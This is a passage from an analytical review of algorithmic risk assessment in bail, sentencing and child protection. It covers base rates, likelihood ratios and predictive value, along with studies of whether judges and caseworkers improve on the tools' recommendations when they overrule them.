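The views described so far differ first on how much a flag reveals about the person flagged. A rule that seldom let judges release flagged defendants would be fairly easy to defend if most of them would commit violence. But if few would, a judge who follows the flag will usually jail someone who would not have harmed anyone. The share who would commit violence depends heavily on how rare the predicted outcome is.

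### From the base rate to the flag

A flag's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really have the predicted outcome. It depends on the base rate, π, and on two properties of the tool. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. The false positive rate, *q*, is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Correct flags make up πs of the whole group and wrong flags make up (1 − π)q, so Bayes' theorem gives:

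PPV = πs / [πs + (1 − π)q]

The same relationship is easier to follow in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (s / q) × [π / (1 − π)]

The term s/q is the likelihood ratio (LR), or how many times as likely the tool is to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not. A flag multiplies the person's prior odds of the outcome by this ratio. If those odds are very low, even a large ratio leaves them low.

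Pollanen turns this into a minimum standard. For a flag to be right at least a share α of the time, the tool needs:

LR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] · [(1 − π) / π]

Doctors have long used this relationship to interpret tests for rare diseases, and Pollanen applies it to flags for rare violence. The bound does not depend on how the tool works, so it applies equally to a points table, a neural network or a judge's hunch. Pollanen estimates that in most American jurisdictions 2 to 5 percent of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony before trial, and that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The table shows the likelihood ratios they would need.

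| Base rate | LR for flags to be right 25% of the time | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

The last column matters because federal bail law requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put that standard at about 75 percent on average.

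### Ten thousand defendants

Suppose a court system assesses 10,000 defendants, of whom 300 (3 percent) would be re-arrested for violence if released. The tool flags 39.6 percent of those 300 and 9.2 percent of the other 9,700.

| | Violent re-arrest if released | No violent re-arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 119 | 892 | 1,011 |
| Not flagged | 181 | 8,808 | 8,989 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

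About 12 percent of flagged defendants turn out to be violent, and the tool flags fewer than half of the violent defendants. The flag is still informative, because the rate of violence is nearly six times as high among flagged defendants as among the rest. If the county had about 1,000 places in a supervision programme, it could reach 119 of the 300 violent defendants by offering the places to flagged defendants, compared with about 30 if it chose at random. The flag can therefore be a sensible way to allocate supervision even though it is a poor reason to believe that a particular defendant will attack someone.

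Pollanen calculated the sensitivity and false positive rate in this example from COMPAS scores and outcomes for 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. That dataset uses a broader definition of violence, under which the base rate was 17.3 percent and the flag was right 47 percent of the time. The example applies the same sensitivity and false positive rate at a lower base rate, which assumes that COMPAS would separate dangerous from harmless defendants equally well there. The likelihood ratio in the Broward County data was 4.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.1 to 5.8. At a 3 percent base rate, a flag would be right about 9 percent of the time at the lower end of that interval and 15 percent at the upper end.

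In New Jersey, 17 percent of people with a flag and 8 percent of people without one had new violent charges. A rough calculation from these rates gives a likelihood ratio of no more than about 2.4, so New Jersey's flag separates people less well than the one in the example. When it flags someone, though, it is right more often, because new violent charges are more common there than the 3 percent assumed above.

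### What a reviewer would have to add

Among flagged defendants in the example, the odds of violence are 119 to 892, or about 1 to 7.5. To raise a flagged defendant's odds of violence to even, a reviewer would need further information with a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, such as a fact that is true of 60 percent of the flagged defendants who would be violent and only 8 percent of those who would not.

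The fact must also be new, because a judge learns little from an old assault conviction that the score has already counted. A recent, credible threat might be strong enough evidence, but a surly manner in court almost certainly is not. Only studies of judges' decisions can show whether they really have information this strong. Information can also lower the risk estimate. A fact that is a third as common among violent defendants as among harmless ones reduces a 12 percent risk to about 4 percent.

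The law does not require a 50 percent risk to detain someone, and Pollanen uses that figure only as a familiar comparison. Someone could reasonably think a 12 percent chance of a killing justifies detention but a 12 percent chance of a bar fight does not. Pollanen notes that legal doctrine has not settled how high the risk must be, and cites a cost-benefit analysis by Stevenson and Mayson that puts the threshold well above 50 percent.

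The number needed to detain is the number of flagged people a court must jail to prevent one violent offence, calculated as 1 divided by the PPV. In the example it is about 8.5, so for each offence prevented, seven or eight people go to jail who would not have committed one. This assumes that jail prevents the offence and does not cause others later. Pollanen adapted the measure from medicine, where doctors may need to give an effective treatment to anywhere from 3 to 100 patients to help one. The comparison makes detention look better than it is, because a detainee loses his liberty for other people's benefit, whereas a patient may benefit from the treatment himself.

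### Why a "good" tool can be wrong about most people it flags

Most evaluations of risk tools report the area under the curve (AUC), and few report how often a flag is right. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, define the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A tool that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1.

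The AUC is the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so it doesn't depend on how common reoffending is. The share of flags that are correct does. Pollanen estimates that flags from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 would be right about 70 percent of the time at a base rate of 50 percent, but only about 10 percent of the time at a base rate of 3 percent.

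For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73, taken from *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 11 studies of six instruments. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants, but judged 14 of those 16 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only two of the 36 studies in their full review measured calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In one of them, the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were.

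Officials sometimes describe AUC values in ways that could mislead a judge. Sacramento County Probation (2022) uses a scale on which an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is "good" and 0.71 or higher is "excellent". These labels compare risk tools with one another, but a judge who hears that a tool is "good" may think its flags are usually right.

An overall rating can also hide poor predictions for one group. Severson and Ferguson studied 22,387 felony cases from Bernalillo County, New Mexico, and rated the Public Safety Assessment "fair" to "good", with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69. But for Black defendants, the violence flag predicted no better than chance. Its likelihood ratio for them is about 1, so it gives a judge no reason to change her estimate of their risk of violence.

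### Recalibration and higher cut-offs

Recalibrating a tool does not make its flags more reliable. If the tool gives a group of defendants a 40 percent risk and only 12 percent are re-arrested for violence, the developers change the 40 to 12. Pollanen proves that this leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged as long as everyone keeps the same risk ranking. Anyone above the old cut-off is also above the corresponding new one, so the tool flags the same 119 people correctly and the same 892 wrongly.

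Recalibration is still worth doing, because a judge learns much more from "12 percent" than from "high risk." Pollanen also wants risk reports to state in plain language how often a flag is correct. For a typical tool at a 3 percent base rate, that would be about one time in nine.

Raising the cut-off usually makes flags more reliable, but it also means more missed cases. Pollanen cites a validation of the Public Safety Assessment, funded by the tool's developer, that reported AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for violence. At a 3 percent base rate, a tool with that accuracy would need a very high cut-off for half of its flags to be correct. It would then flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

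### How heavier policing can make a flag less reliable

Many tools add up marks on a person's record, such as arrests, pending charges and missed court dates. Where police patrol more heavily, they create more of these marks, including for people who would never hurt anyone. Pollanen uses a model to show what this can do. In the model, 3 percent of the people in each of two groups are violent, and a tool counts ten possible marks. Each mark appears on the records of 15 percent of the harmless people in the lightly policed group and 35 percent of those in the heavily policed group. Violent people have the same marks in both groups.

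With the same cut-off, the tool flags 62.4 percent of the violent people in each group. But it also flags 1.1 percent of the non-violent people in the lightly policed group and 14.8 percent in the other. Flags are correct 64 percent of the time in the lightly policed group and 11 percent in the other, even though the score is calculated the same way for both.

Pollanen chose these numbers to isolate one mechanism, and they do not describe any real tool. If police also record more about violent people in the heavily policed group, the gap shrinks slightly. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants but 2.9 times the false positive rate. This fits the model but does not show that policing caused the difference, since unequal re-arrest rates could also produce unequal false positive rates. If policing is the cause, developers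 cannot solve the problem by moving the cut-off or adding a fairness constraint, because the records no longer contain the information they would need.

### Where the arithmetic is weaker

Flags are right more often when the outcome is common. Pollanen puts the rate of re-arrest for any offence at 20 to 30 percent, and at those base rates a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 would be right between half and two-thirds of the time. The New York simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues mainly concerned missed court dates, so the bound limits them much less than it limits a violence flag, but the risk of a missed court date is also a weaker reason to jail someone than the risk of violence.

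Base rates also vary with the place and the definition. The Pretrial Services Agency (PSA, 2026), which supervises defendants in Washington, DC, reports that 12 percent of them were re-arrested in the 2025 fiscal year. Among those charged with a violent or dangerous crime, 1.3 percent, or nine people, were re-arrested for another. At that rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 76 for half the people flagged to be re-arrested for another such crime.

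The data record arrests, not crimes, so some people counted in the table as false positives will have committed unreported offences, and some of the re-arrested will be innocent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more trust in studies of missed court dates, whose results depend less on how many police officers a city employs.

Pollanen thinks the strongest objection to the analysis is that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges presumably jail the flagged defendants who look most dangerous, so New Jersey's figure of 17 percent may be too low for all flagged defendants. Pollanen replies that even if the true base rate were 6 percent instead of 3, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for its flags to be right half the time. Pollanen also cites a study of judges who were assigned cases roughly at random, which found that releasing borderline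 detainees increased violent crime by about half a percentage point. This result is reassuring about borderline defendants but is little evidence about those whom every judge would jail.

Pollanen adds that if jailed defendants really are far more dangerous, judges must already be identifying them without the tool. This reply is weaker because, in courts that use a score, judges may have used it to identify some of those defendants.

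### Predicting how lives turn out

Welfare offices, schools and child protection agencies predict other outcomes, such as eviction or failure at school. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge. In 2017, 160 teams received almost 13,000 facts about each of 4,242 American families, mostly collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. The teams used these facts to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff.

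The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 if a model does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 if it is perfect. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. For eviction, the models made their largest errors on the families who lost their homes.

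The challenge covered only six outcomes, so its organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility by predicting 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the selected models did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the elaborate procedure typically improved R² by only 0.01 over a model that used a single fact.

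A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. The violence flag in the example of 10,000 defendants also has an R² of about 0.03, and it marks a group with nearly six times the rate of violence. But a low R² means that people with similar records go on to lead very different lives. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why. They concluded that such unpredictability should be expected in many cases, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

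Real agencies' predictions could be more or less accurate than those made from this survey. Agencies often predict weeks or months ahead, whereas Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead. Agencies may also have records on far more people. But they usually know less about each person, and they have to apply patterns from past cases to a later period, when those patterns may have changed.

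### Whether more data has changed the picture

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults under 46 would have a child within three years. Some teams could train their models on government records for about 4 million people. Others trained theirs on a survey with known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people.

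The best model trained on government records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it picked had one. The best survey model identified 66 percent, and 91 percent of the people it picked had a child. These results imply likelihood ratios of about 7 for the government records and roughly 35 for the survey. The survey figure is imprecise because it is based on only 395 people. Births were somewhat more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also made smaller errors when the researchers compared both models on the same people.

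The survey data predicted so well largely because they included people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child. When the researchers removed those answers, performance dropped substantially, and other variables could not make up for the loss. By contrast, adding more records of the same kind helped very little once a model had data on about 100,000 people. A court cannot easily get equally useful answers, because a defendant who plans an attack has a strong reason to deny it.

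Some prediction errors are due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conceiving and carrying a pregnancy to term, and found that even a model with perfect information about people's intentions would make some mistakes. The real models were much less accurate than that, so better data or methods could still improve them.

Language models have produced mixed results. In the Dutch contest, where teams submitted their predictions in 2024, a language model fine-tuned on written life histories did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models predicted the life satisfaction of people in 64 countries less accurately than ordinary regression did. Both studies used models that are now old.

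The most favourable recent result comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey to predict the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. The model predicted the right type of event 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as any rival. This is real progress, especially on timing, but some event always came next in this test, whereas a court has to judge whether one rare event will happen at all before the trial.

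By late 2026, more data and newer methods had improved some predictions without making individual lives predictable in general. None of these studies tested a courtroom tool, and Cantrell and colleagues consider it an open question how well the newest methods would do on their data. But a typical violence flag would need a likelihood ratio about eight times higher to be right half the time at a 3 percent base rate, and the Dutch results suggest that adding more records of the same kind will not raise it that far. A vendor that claims to have reached that level can prove it by publishing two figures from the place where a court will use the tool: the share of people later re-arrested for violence whom the tool had flagged, and the share of everyone else whom it had flagged.

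## Whether judges improve on the predictions they overrule

A judge who overrules a violence flag will often be right, because most flagged defendants would not commit a violent offence. But a judge can also overrule correct flags, or jail people whom the tool would release. To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to compare judges who decide alone, judges who see a tool's recommendation, and the tool by itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that these comparisons can give different results. A tool might predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

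### Sixty-two judges in one city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the value of overrides most directly. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's risk tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and jailed 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

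A judge may override because she wants to release more people in general, or because she thinks the tool has misjudged this defendant. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores:

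effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. The rates cover only released defendants. A positive result means the judge did worse than the tool. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does gets zero, even if the judge is more lenient than the tool's designers.

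As in the New York bail study, the researchers could not observe how the people a judge jailed would have behaved if released, so they again relied on near-random assignment of cases to judges, here through the court's shift system. For everyone with a score at or below a certain level, they calculated what share each judge had released and how many of those released then missed court or were rearrested. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the group's misconduct rate if nobody in it had been jailed. Repeating this at many score levels gave the tool's expected results at every release rate they needed. At the lower scores they hardly had to extend the line, because some judges released almost everyone.

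On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better, with a standard error of about six points. When they replaced the city's points system with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, 95 percent of the judges did worse than the model.

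They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than a lottery would have at the same release rate. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that most judges predicted worse than the tool. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, while 15.9 percent of those it released did. Since the court released 83 percent, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people it jailed would have committed misconduct if released. That is possible, but the 14.7 percent has a standard error of one point, and the 69 percent has a standard error of 14 points.

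The result doesn't seem to depend on which types of misconduct the judges cared about most. The researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its harm to society. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the result is weaker evidence about courts where judges may also consider a defendant's job or children.

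The judges worked under poor conditions for careful review. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders contributed little. If the young man in New Jersey had appeared in this court, his lawyer would probably have mentioned the weak earlier charge after the judge had already decided. The study is therefore strong evidence against overrides made quickly from a written report, but weaker evidence against those that follow a proper hearing.

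### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to copy how the better judges used the recorded facts and another to copy how the weaker judges used them. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the two groups differed in how they used information outside the tool.

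The written report contained some of this information. The weaker judges were harder than the better ones on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also easier than the better judges on people when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

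The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rates by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case had almost no bearing on the defendants who came afterwards. Across all judges, release rates fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by close to zero for white defendants. The misconduct rate of the people they released did not detectably improve.

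In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, and less to race. Consistent with these answers, they set money bail about ten percentage points less often than the other judges for defendants with the same score, and more often ordered supervision or conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. Some of their apparent advantage in prediction could therefore come from choosing better conditions, because a judge who sends a defendant to treatment may prevent misconduct that she would not have predicted any better than the tool.

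A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would struggle to identify them. The researchers defined the better group loosely, as every judge with less than a 90 percent probability of underperforming the tool. Experience, party and a law degree did not predict who was in this group, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Skill persisted to some extent, since a judge estimated from her early cases to be one point worse than the tool was on average about 0.7 points worse in her later cases, but the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to be reliable. The researchers suggest giving judges regular feedback about the people they released, which would not require the court to rank judges.

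### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic judges all saw the tool's recommendation, so their results cannot show what they would have done without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported early results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared judges' decisions with and without a tool's recommendation. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In both groups, the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court that requires no payment in advance.

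In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation made the same choice as the tool 70 percent of the time, so their agreement cannot have been deference. Among judges who had seen it, agreement was 75.5 percent. Both groups set cash bail in about a quarter of cases, so the recommendation seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people did.

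When judges saw the tool's recommendations, they rejected nearly half of those for cash bail and about a ninth of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city. In both places, judges rejected a larger share of the tool's harsher recommendations than of its more lenient ones.

To find out whether the recommendation improved decisions, the researchers had to compare both needless cash bail and signature bonds that went wrong. They could observe only the second kind of mistake, but they could compare both because the case numbers split defendants almost at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause trouble on a signature bond.

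Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and judges give signature bonds to 750 in each. In the group without the tool, 150 of the 750 are rearrested, and in the group with it, 140 are. The judges with the tool must then have set cash bail for ten more of the people who would have been rearrested, and so for ten fewer of those who would not. They made 20 fewer mistakes, although nobody knows how many either group made in total. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the general rule is:

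change in mistakes = 2 × change in people rearrested on a signature bond + change in people given cash bail

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this calculation uses figures evaluators already rely on. For example, a lender can count how many loans its officers approve and how many of those loans default, with and without a tool.

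In Dane County, the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the judges' mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. Imai and colleagues had found hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, with no substantial effect on racial differences. All these results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present theirs as an illustration of the method. Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of lost liberty, because some people pay it and go home.

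### Why the tool did worse alone in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that if the court had always followed the recommendations, it would have set needless cash bail more often than the judges did, especially for non-white defendants. For violence, the judges' decisions were better if a needless cash bail counted at least about a third as much as a missed violent arrest. For missed court dates, they were better only if a needless cash bail counted at least 1.6 times as much as a missed appearance. Below these levels, the data did not clearly favour the judges or the recommendations.

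This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic result, and also the New York simulations in which a model outperformed judges. Much of the conflict may arise because the Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judges. It recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, whereas the judges imposed it on 25 percent. A judge who predicted as well as her colleagues would also make more needless cash bail decisions if she were that much stricter. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, but the Wisconsin comparison did not. The trial therefore gives good reason not to make Dane County's recommendations binding, but it doesn't show that the county's judges rank defendants better than the scores do. The county could have kept the scores and changed the table that converts them into recommendations.

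The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an older language model, giving it the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses. The model was also harsher than the judges and made more mistakes.

### Utah's judges and the same tool

A later trial found the opposite pattern with the same scores. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where chance determined whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment. The judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They had the charges, an officer's paragraph or two about the arrest, and any criminal records they chose to look up online.

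The table compares the two trials, using percentages worked out from their published counts. "Release" means release without cash bail.

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges ordered release without seeing the tool | 75% | 18% |
| Judges ordered release after seeing it | 74% | 24% |
| Judges agreed with the tool without seeing it | 70% | 42% |
| Judges agreed with it after seeing it | 76% | 48% |

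The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, but it was stricter than the judges in Wisconsin and far more lenient than the judges in Utah. So whether a tool is "harsher than judges" depends as much on the local judges as on the tool. In both trials, showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points, but in Utah this meant that more people were released.

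Utah's judges rejected about half of all the recommendations they saw, twice the share in Wisconsin. That might reassure someone worried about automation bias, but it wouldn't reassure a defendant whose judge read two paragraphs about him, rejected a recommendation to release him, and set bail he couldn't afford.

Researchers can say less about how the tool would have done alone in Utah than in Wisconsin. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge set cash bail and the tool would have released the person without it, because nobody observed that person on release without bail. These made up 7 to 9 percent of cases in Wisconsin but around half in Utah. If both kinds of mistake count equally and researchers have no other information, the formula D'Amour sets out gives a range of possible differences in error rates that is twice as wide as this share. The range is less than 20 percentage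 points wide in Wisconsin and more than 90 in Utah, which would be too wide to be useful.

Imai and colleagues made a stronger assumption for Utah. They had the same files that the judges read, so they assumed that once they accounted for everything in the files, it was effectively chance whether a judge set bail for a defendant or released them. This assumption is more believable when judges decide on paper than when they hold a hearing. It would fail if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

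### Predicting risk and predicting what a decision will do

Wang and colleagues objected that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The Utah researchers make a similar point precise by sorting defendants into four types.

| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
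| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent risk of rearrest without bail. Cash bail would reduce the risk to 15 percent for people like the first defendant, preventing 25 rearrests per 100 people, but would not change it for people like the second. The two defendants would get the same risk score despite this difference.

A "triage score" would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each type. Nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail, so researchers can never confirm his type. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning separate values to what happens after the judge's decision and what would have happened after the alternative. For example, a court could count setting bail as an additional harm if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. When the two values are added together, the researchers can compare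 ways of deciding using average outcomes for similar defendants, without knowing any individual's type.

They have not built a triage score for any court. They used the framework to reanalyse the Utah trial, and found that whether the tool helped depended on how much weight they gave to each kind of harm. The more harmful they considered cash bail to be, the wider the range of other values under which judges did better with the tool, because seeing it made judges more lenient. For some combinations of values, the data did not show whether judges did better with the tool or without it.

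In the mid-Atlantic study, most judges predicted misconduct less accurately than the tool. The judges who outperformed it also ordered treatment and supervision more often, and a score that estimates only risk doesn't help a judge decide when to do that. Comparing predictions therefore doesn't fully answer whether judges improve on the tool.

### Recommendations and blame

Courts usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes judges' behaviour. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025) to study the effect of the recommendation alone in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Kentucky's judges already received each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, when a new policy began recommending that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same.

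Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50 percent relative to those for high-risk defendants. Part of this increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To estimate how often they had ignored it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Judges appeared to have used the label in about 80 percent of cases before the policy. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

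Albright suggests that the recommendation worked by changing who would take the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that official policy recommended it. The share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no pending cases, convictions or missed court dates. This supports the explanation, because judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk without the label. However, the study did not measure blame directly, and a larger share of lenient decisions is not necessarily an improvement.

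The same pressure could work against the young man in New Jersey, because a judge who released him would go against the official recommendation. Kentucky's policy recommended only leniency, so the study cannot show how strongly a recommendation to detain would influence judges.

Mistaken recommendations can also influence judges. Albright describes earlier research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave. This comes closer to showing over-reliance than any agreement rate does, because the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong.

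### Sentencing, and the studies taken together

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had one lawful aim, but sentencing judges also have to consider punishment and blame. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects of giving risk scores to sentencing judges in Virginia. The judges responded to the scores, but the researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores.

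Those overrides were bad as predictions, because young people do reoffend more. But many judges think a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing, and the law has long let them act on that belief. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method harder to apply to sentencing. Outcome data alone cannot show whether an override that raises the reoffending rate is a mistake or the result of pursuing an aim that the score leaves out.

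In a 2019 meta-analysis, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found that courts and agencies that adopted risk tools had slightly lower rates of detention and other restrictive placements, and slightly less reoffending. Neither difference remained statistically significant once the researchers left out studies with a high risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed more recent work, likewise conclude that tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

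### Too much deference, or too little?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and many other rules are meant to stop officials from following software blindly. The judges in these studies often overruled the software, and in the mid-Atlantic city most of them made worse predictions than it did. This might suggest that legislators should have worried more about officials wrongly overruling software.

Although the mid-Atlantic judges often overrode the recommendations, their release rate still fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Better and weaker judges reacted to the switch almost identically. The same judge can give a recommendation too much weight in one case and reject a sound one in another.

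The mid-Atlantic study gives courts the best reason to restrict overrides, but how far it applies depends on how closely a court resembles the one studied. If judges spend a few minutes with a report, have no lawyer to correct it, and may consider only the risk of misconduct, most of their overrides will probably make predictions worse. Nobody has yet made the same measurement in courts that hold real hearings. The Wisconsin judges did hear from lawyers, and showing them the tool neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt.

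A better trial could resolve much of this. Researchers would randomly choose which cases came with a recommendation, as in Wisconsin and Utah. Every judge would record a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation, so researchers could tell whether the judge agreed with it or deferred to it. They would compare the judges' decisions with the tool's at the same release rate, and record lost jobs and days in jail as well as rearrests. Judges would also give a brief reason for each override, so researchers could separate overrides that corrected an outdated record from those based on a bad feeling or a view about how much a young man is to blame.

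The hardest part would be learning about the people whom judges now jail. To do so, a court could randomly decide whether to release a defendant under supervision when the defendant is near the cut-off and the judge and the tool disagree. Many judges would refuse to decide a person's liberty by chance, and some victims would object too. But chance already plays a large part in who is released in a city where near-random shifts determine which judge a defendant sees, and judges' release rates range from about 70 to more than 95 percent.

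## Whether reviewers outside the courts catch errors, and what helps them

Bail judges work in public, and in some courts a lawyer can correct them. Caseworkers, job-centre advisers and recruiters mostly review automated outputs in an office, with nobody there to speak for the person concerned, so they may miss errors that a defence lawyer would have pointed out. But they often have information the software lacks, because they have taken the phone call, held the interview or read the application.

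To test whether reviewers catch errors, researchers need cases in which they know the output was wrong. They can invent such cases in a laboratory, but no agency would deliberately give its staff false scores about children who may be in danger. A software fault in Pennsylvania created real cases by giving agency staff false scores of this kind.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports a family to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool estimates how likely each child is to enter foster care or be reported again. The worker sees the highest score in the family, on a scale of 1 to 20. If a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

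The county later found that the software had been reading some facts in its databases as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model would have produced from the correct data. They studied 11,802 reports and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After the visits, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and 15 percent of the others. Workers were also about equally likely to visit families whose true foster care score was 18 or more whether the displayed score was right or more than 12 points too low.

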